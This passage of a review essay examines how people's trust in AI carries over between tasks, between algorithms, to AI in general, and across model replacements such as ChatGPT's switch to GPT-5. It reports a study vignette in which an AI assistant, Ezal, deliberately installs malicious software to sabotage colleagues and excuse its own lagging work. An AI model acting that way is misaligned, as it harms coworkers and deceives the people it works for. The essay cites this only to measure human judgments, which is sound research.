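A small study of an AI agent seems to contradict the idea that people form one opinion of an assistant. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. Students trusted the agent least when emailing a professor, with an average rating of 3.10 on a five-point scale. They also most wanted it to ask before acting on that task, at 4.65. Trust didn't drop as much for checking which version of an assignment to submit, which had higher stakes but a result students could verify.

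Some students regretted letting the agent act, even when they rated its work as successful, because it hadn't shown them what it was about to do. Their trust seems to have depended both on how competent they thought the agent was and on whether they could check or undo its actions. In Hoff and Bashir's model, this would be situational trust, whereas the beliefs that carried over in the larger experiment were learned. A person can believe an agent is equally capable at every task and still refuse to let it send emails. The students did each task only once, so the study can't show whether a bad result on one task lowered their expectations of the next.

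### From one algorithm to another

If people carry beliefs between one assistant's tasks, they may also carry them between different AI systems. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) tested this in a survey-based experiment with several algorithms. Biswas and colleagues report that, in this experiment, poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. Richardson and colleagues propose that a bad result lowers people's confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together. The short conference paper reports a single experiment, so it is weaker evidence than two larger sets of studies on how distrust spreads.

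*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In the first, 205 people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had been cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm doing the same work in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, and the second group rated a person doing that work. On a scale from 1 to 7, ratings averaged 5.32 for the Kentucky algorithm and 4.84 for the Kentucky person, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers found differences of about the same size in a representative American sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology.

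These studies compared failures by algorithms with failures by people, but every participant read about a failure. Participants might have given the second algorithm a worse rating even if they had never heard of the first. To address this, Longoni and colleagues told participants in another study that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations were wrong on average. The difference between algorithm and person was larger in that study, at 0.55 standard deviations, but participants could still have thought that algorithms did worse than the average.

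The best evidence that the first failure mattered comes from a study of 403 people. Some read that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms, which therefore had little in common. They rated the second algorithm 4.64 on average, compared with 5.28 among people who had not read this, and the gap between algorithm and person almost disappeared. If participants had simply disliked algorithms, learning that algorithms differ should not have helped. But the description was emphatic, so some people may have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear.

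People in these studies reasoned much as they should under the carry-over model, treating one algorithm's failure as evidence about another until they had a reason to think the two were unrelated. They may have assumed too much similarity at the start. Longoni and colleagues argue that government algorithms are unlikely to be alike, since agencies buy them from various suppliers or build their own.

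Human oversight had a similar effect. In a study of 304 people, those who had read about a failed algorithm in Michigan rated an algorithm in Ohio 5.39 if it would make the final decision, but 4.30 if it would only assist a person. Oversight may have stopped distrust from spreading, or people may have expected the human to catch the algorithm's errors.

### Judging all AIs by one

The algorithms in Longoni and colleagues' studies did the same job in different states, so these results concern a fairly narrow class of systems. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested whether one AI's behaviour affects opinions of AIs in general. Participants read about a human or AI assistant at work. The assistant either followed normal procedure or disrupted its colleagues' work by deliberately installing malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind.

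In the first study, about 720 participants rated chatbot assistants or human personal assistants as a group. In the second, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 participants rated AIs and humans in general. The table shows how strongly participants associated each group with immoral behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings of human groups come from participants who read about a human assistant, and the ratings of AI groups come from those who read about an artificial one.

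| Group that participants rated | After a neutral act | After an immoral act | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

In the first study, the increase was somewhat larger for chatbots than for human assistants, but the difference was not significant (p = .07), so the study doesn't support Longoni and colleagues' conclusion that people generalize more from a machine's failure than from a person's. The second study does support it, since one AI's misconduct affected opinions of all AIs, while one person's misconduct hardly affected opinions of humanity. This difference accounted for about 4% of the variance not explained by other factors.

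Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as more similar to one another than humans are. Another explanation is that people know far more about humans. Everyone has met people who behave badly, so one more case is no surprise. Many participants seldom used AI, so they had little experience to weigh against the story. The double standard is in how far opinions moved. Even after reading about Ezal's sabotage, participants still associated AIs with immoral behaviour less than they did humans (3.61 compared with 4.15).

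The size of the shift matters for general trust because it suggests that people's opinions of AI in general are not very settled, at least on moral questions. One story could not have moved those opinions by a whole point if they had the weight of a thousand past experiences. However, participants gave their ratings just after reading the story, so the shift may have been brief. The researchers also measured judgments of moral character, not trust, and a deliberate act of sabotage is more alarming than a wrong answer about grammar.

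People don't always spread blame this widely. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) combined two studies, with 323 participants in total, in which a human expert sometimes made a mistake and in some conditions had help from an AI. The mistake lowered trust in the expert but did not significantly change trust in the AI that helped correct it, or in the expert and AI as a team. Participants could see who had made the error, and the AI had worked as intended. Because the error was human, the result doesn't show that people would distinguish as clearly between two AIs if one of them failed.

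### When the model changes but the name stays

All these experiments assume that people know which system they are judging. This is less certain when a company replaces the model behind a product. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a strong backlash led the company to temporarily restore GPT-4o for paying users, before withdrawing it in February 2026. The model can also change within a conversation. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) cites an OpenAI post explaining that ChatGPT may switch models when a conversation turns to sensitive or emotional topics.

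Some users trusted the model and not the product. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts about the change. Some users complained that they had lost a dependable collaborator and got a less competent one under the same product name. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." But people who post complaints are not typical users, and 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, for instance as a companion. The posts therefore don't show how much of the reaction was a loss of trust. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* suggests the reaction may have been closer to grief than to a judgment about lost capability.

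Users who don't notice that a model has been replaced may make the opposite mistake and trust the new model because of the old one's record. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) cites earlier research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. In the paper's own experiment, participants corrected a simple computer agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each of five rounds of corrections, the researchers picked the available version that best matched the corrections, though it could still score lower than the old version. Three of the four groups saw the two versions side by side and could accept or reject the new one, while the fourth group got it automatically.

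Participants tended to assume that updates were improvements, even though those who compared versions had been warned that an update could make the agent worse. They judged updates more accurately when they saw the old and new versions side by side in a situation where they behaved very differently. This helped most when the new version was worse. Participants had supplied the corrections themselves, which gave them a reason to expect improvement, so the bias may be weaker for a commercial chatbot.

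The carry-over model also applies when one AI model replaces another, with ρ now measuring how closely the new model's accuracy is related to the old one's. A user should keep some of her old opinion if the two models are similar, but she can't judge how much to keep if she doesn't know the model has changed. She also needs to know which tasks are affected, as the clerk needed to when an update moved her invoice aid's errors from handwriting to foreign currencies.

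A product name can therefore refer to something between a particular system and a class of systems. If a researcher had asked ChatGPT users how much they trusted it in July 2025 and again that September, most would have been rating two different models. If trust fell, the cause could be errors by the new model, regret at losing the old one, or a change in opinion of AI in general. Recording the model and task with each rating would rule out some of these explanations, and a separate question about AI in general would help distinguish the rest.
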